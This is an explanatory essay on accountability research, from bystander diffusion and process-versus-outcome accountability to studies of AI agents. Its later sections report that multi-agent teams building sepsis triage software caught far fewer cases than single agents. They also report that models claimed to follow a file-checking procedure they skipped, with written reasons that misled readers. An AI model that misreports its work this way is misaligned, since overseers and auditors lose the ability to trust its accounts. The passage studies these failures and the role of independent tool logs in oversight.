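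Diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to feel less responsible for acting when others could act instead. John Darley and Bibb Latané made it famous in 1968 with experiments in which bystanders were less likely to help in an emergency when they believed others were also aware of it. The effect is related to the problem of many hands but occurs before the harm, making people less likely to prevent it.

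Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the same pattern in AI agents. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

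No system could both meet the detection goal and keep to the budget. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient, while a system that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half the cases. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice, so they compared a single agent with a team in which a manager agent assigned each of eight others a piece of the software.

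Teams built on three of the five models caught far fewer cases than a single agent using the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and five or less for the other two models. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company that has tested only one agent therefore can't assume that a team of them will make the same choices.

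A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished system on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams tended to do each of these less often. An agent that had written one part of the software often left problems in other parts alone.

The researchers then estimated how much of the improvement from each change to the team was associated with these three behaviours, combining results from all five models.

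| Change to the team | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Part that the three behaviours don't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Use one agent instead | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Add a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Name a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Have the manager write a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Name a lead and write the document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The manager made one of the eight agents the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system, and let it change any file, including other agents' files. The safety document seems to have made each agent more cautious within its own part, though it did not make agents test more. Only the safety lead and the document together reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent.

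Companies often try some of the changes that failed. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had orders to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either, and neither did requiring agents to report concerns to the manager. A memo reminding every department at the fish distributor that safety was its job might have achieved as little.

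The evidence that diffusion caused the gap is good but not conclusive. The researchers did not randomly assign teams to test their software, so the teams that tested may have differed in other ways. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it was instructed to base its answers on quotations. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. All five models came from Anthropic.

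A safety lead among AI agents is also not accountable in the way a human is. It has a job and the authority to do it, but it loses nothing if patients die. Assigning the job together with the authority helped in these experiments, though no agent faced a penalty for failing. A hospital that used such a team would still need someone to answer for whether the team had a safety lead.

### Judging people on how they decide

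An employer can judge its staff on how they make decisions or on how the decisions turn out. Psychologists call these process accountability and outcome accountability. Control-existence accountability is a narrow kind of process accountability. It covers only whether certain steps took place, whereas a psychologist might ask people to explain all their reasoning.

In early experiments, people tended to judge better when they were accountable for their process than when they were accountable for outcomes. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates reported in 1996 that people who expected to explain how they made their judgments gave better-calibrated probabilities. Someone is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, who already wants to hit the ball but needs to know how. A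 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock also found that process accountability tended to improve judgment and that outcome accountability often had bad side effects.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe the usual explanations. People who must deliver a result they can't fully control become anxious and think more rigidly, while those who must defend their method know they will be safe if they have been careful, so they look at more of the evidence. In one experiment the paper cites, process accountability also made people less likely to keep investing in a failing project just because they had already spent money on it.

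*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found this benefit in simple tasks, where people can weigh each piece of information separately, but not in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece depends on the others. Another experiment's result is given in the title of its paper, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

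Patil and colleagues have a more basic objection to applying this research to companies. In most of the experiments, participants had to justify their method to someone without knowing what that person considered a good one, so the safest response was to think hard and consider every side. An employee usually knows what the boss, the auditor or the regulator wants to see, and it is safest to do that even if the method is bad. The experiments may also have set a different tone for the two groups. People accountable for process often got an interview, which suggests that somebody values their opinion, while people accountable for outcomes sometimes got only a bonus for being right.

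### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a much longer test in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. Their 1,850 participants forecast world events from August 2014 to June 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could change their forecasts until a question closed.

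Everyone in the three main groups took the same 90-minute course in good forecasting habits, for example looking up how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned people to different kinds of accountability:

- **Outcome:** only accuracy counted.
- **Process:** half the score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from trained readers who rated the forecasters' written reasons.
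- **Combined:** accuracy and process counted equally.

Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, on which lower is better. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives the correct answer a probability of p scores 2(1 − p)². Scores range from 0 for complete confidence in the correct answer to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong one, and a 50% forecast scores 0.5.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often their reasons led a reader to change a forecast |
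|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

Always giving the correct answer a 63% chance would score about 0.28, and always giving it a 59% chance would score about 0.33. Individual forecasters in the two groups differed less than the group averages did. Individuals in the process group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group on questions that opened early in the season, but less accurate on later ones.

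This timing helps explain why the tournament contradicts the earlier experiments. Most of those lasted a single session, long enough for people to think more carefully but not to find out that a method is failing and try another. Over ten months, forecasters accountable for accuracy could drop advice that didn't suit a question. Those accountable for process had less reason to, because they earned points by following the advice.

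The process scores also rewarded some effort that did not improve forecasts. In all three groups, people who reported using more of the course's advice were more accurate, yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use that advice, was the least accurate. Readers rated the process group's written reasons as more useful than the outcome group's, mostly because they were longer and applied more of the advice. When readers changed their forecasts after reading someone's reasons, they became more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group the writer belonged to. The process group's reasons were therefore more persuasive but no more helpful, which is worrying for anyone who judges a company's controls by reading its documents.

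Chang and colleagues tested only one form of process accountability, and a better form might have led to more accurate forecasts. Forecasters in the process group got scores once a month, while those in the outcome group got them about three times a month, so some of the outcome group's advantage may have come from more frequent feedback. The results also support holding people accountable for both process and outcomes. Forecasters under combined accountability were almost as accurate as the outcome group and gave reasons nearly as persuasive as the process group's.

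### From experiments to companies

The tournament was unusually good for learning from results because each question had a clear answer, the answers arrived every few weeks, and a bad forecast hurt nobody. Some work with AI agents is similar. A manager whose agent orders stock for 80 shops learns within days which shops have run out, so judging her on the results can teach her to set up the agent better.

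Other results never become visible. The garden centre chain did not learn how the applicants its agent wrongly rejected would have performed. If the chain judged its recruitment manager only on whether the new staff did well, she would have no reason to suspect a problem. Serious accidents are also too rare for a company to learn much from them. In such cases a company has to judge people partly on process, but it can choose a measure more closely tied to the harm than whether they completed a form, such as how many deliberately planted errors they catch.

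*A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* followed 3,266 managers who rated 17,149 employees at one company. The study found no evidence that accountability, which experts often recommend as a remedy for discrimination, narrowed the gaps between the ratings of white and minority employees. It concludes that a small sample or inattentive managers probably do not explain the result.

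Accountability can also make a group worse at deciding together. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising managers, simulated a meeting about an advertisement. According to the study, people who must justify themselves may defend the style of thinking their department prefers, with researchers favouring numbers and creative staff favouring intuition. Security engineers and product managers could have the same problem when deciding together whether to stop an agent.

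*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability had effects only under certain conditions. On tasks that involved a lot of chance or were politically charged, making people accountable generally did not help and sometimes did harm. These results fit poorly with those of the tournament, which also involved politics and chance. A company that changes what its staff answer for should measure whether they make fewer mistakes afterwards, because the experiments so far do not guarantee that they will.

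### When an agent says it followed the procedure

All of these forms of accountability assume that someone can find out what happened. With an AI agent, the easiest way is to ask it or read the summary it writes at the end of a task. Shin (*The Compliance Gap*, 2026) tested whether such accounts are reliable. In the basic experiment, a model was supposed to check 50 files by opening each one individually, but it also had a tool that could process them all at once. Shin compared the model's account with a log of its tool calls, which the surrounding software records automatically.

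The study defines the compliance gap as the share of sessions in which a model says it will follow the procedure, minus the share in which it does. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and followed it in none, a gap of 100 percentage points. The six models followed the procedure in none of the 60 sessions that used the basic wording.

But wording made a large difference. The basic instruction described the job only as checking some files. When the instruction explicitly forbade reading them in a batch, four of the six models complied at least 90% of the time, while GPT-4o still never did. Removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0% to about 75%. Shin also tried sending one corrective message in 30 sessions with the basic wording, and the models then followed the procedure in all of them.

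Compliance also varied with the kind of procedure.

| What the model was supposed to do | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing a file | 4% |
| Read three sources separately, compare them, then decide | 20% |
| Report on each file before opening the next | 63% |
| Write down a reason for each decision | 97% |

The models had no batch tool in the personal data task, so they were not just taking an available shortcut. Shin's explanation is that models learn to give detailed reasons because developers train them on people's ratings of their text, and raters like such reasons but can't see whether a model masked the data first. Holmstrom and Milgrom described the same problem for teachers whose pay depends on test scores.

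The results in the table are a problem for companies that use an agent's written reasons as evidence of care. Models most reliably followed the procedure that produces a record. An auditor who read 50 well-written reasons might conclude that the agent had also followed its other instructions, and could easily be wrong.

Readers were poor at telling whether a model had followed the procedure. Shin gave nine people the models' text without the logs. By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure, so honest agents got no credit. AI models that judged the same text were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, against about 33% for guessing. An automatic check of the tool log was right at least 95% of the time.

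Shin also argues mathematically that no reader can close this gap from text alone. The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that analysing a message can't extract information the message doesn't contain. If a model writes the same report whether or not it opened the files, nobody can tell from the report whether it did. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens, though, and the AI judges did better than chance, so the text contained some clues. Shin's claim that the gap can't be detected from text is therefore too strong, although the theorem does support keeping an independent log.

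The study has a single author, used only five to ten runs for many of its comparisons, and relied on readers who were not experts. The models it tested are well behind those that companies use in late 2026, so newer agents may follow procedures more often. People have the same failing, and Shin cites audits of surgical checklists that found a gap of 96.5 percentage points. Even if the study's percentages are out of date, a company has little reason to rely on an agent's own account when the software that runs the agent's tools can record what it did.

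When a company relies on the UK defence of reasonable procedures, a court should therefore give little weight to an agent's statement that it checked every invoice. Yao proposes that courts rely on the log of the interaction between user and agent. That log is good evidence of what the user asked for and what the agent promised, but only a record of tool calls can show whether the agent did it. The agent should not be able to edit that record.

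A log of tool calls can show that an agent opened all 50 invoices, but not whether it noticed the one with the wrong total. Shin therefore planted errors in the files and checked whether the models found them. The energy supplier could similarly add false disconnections to its employee's queue.
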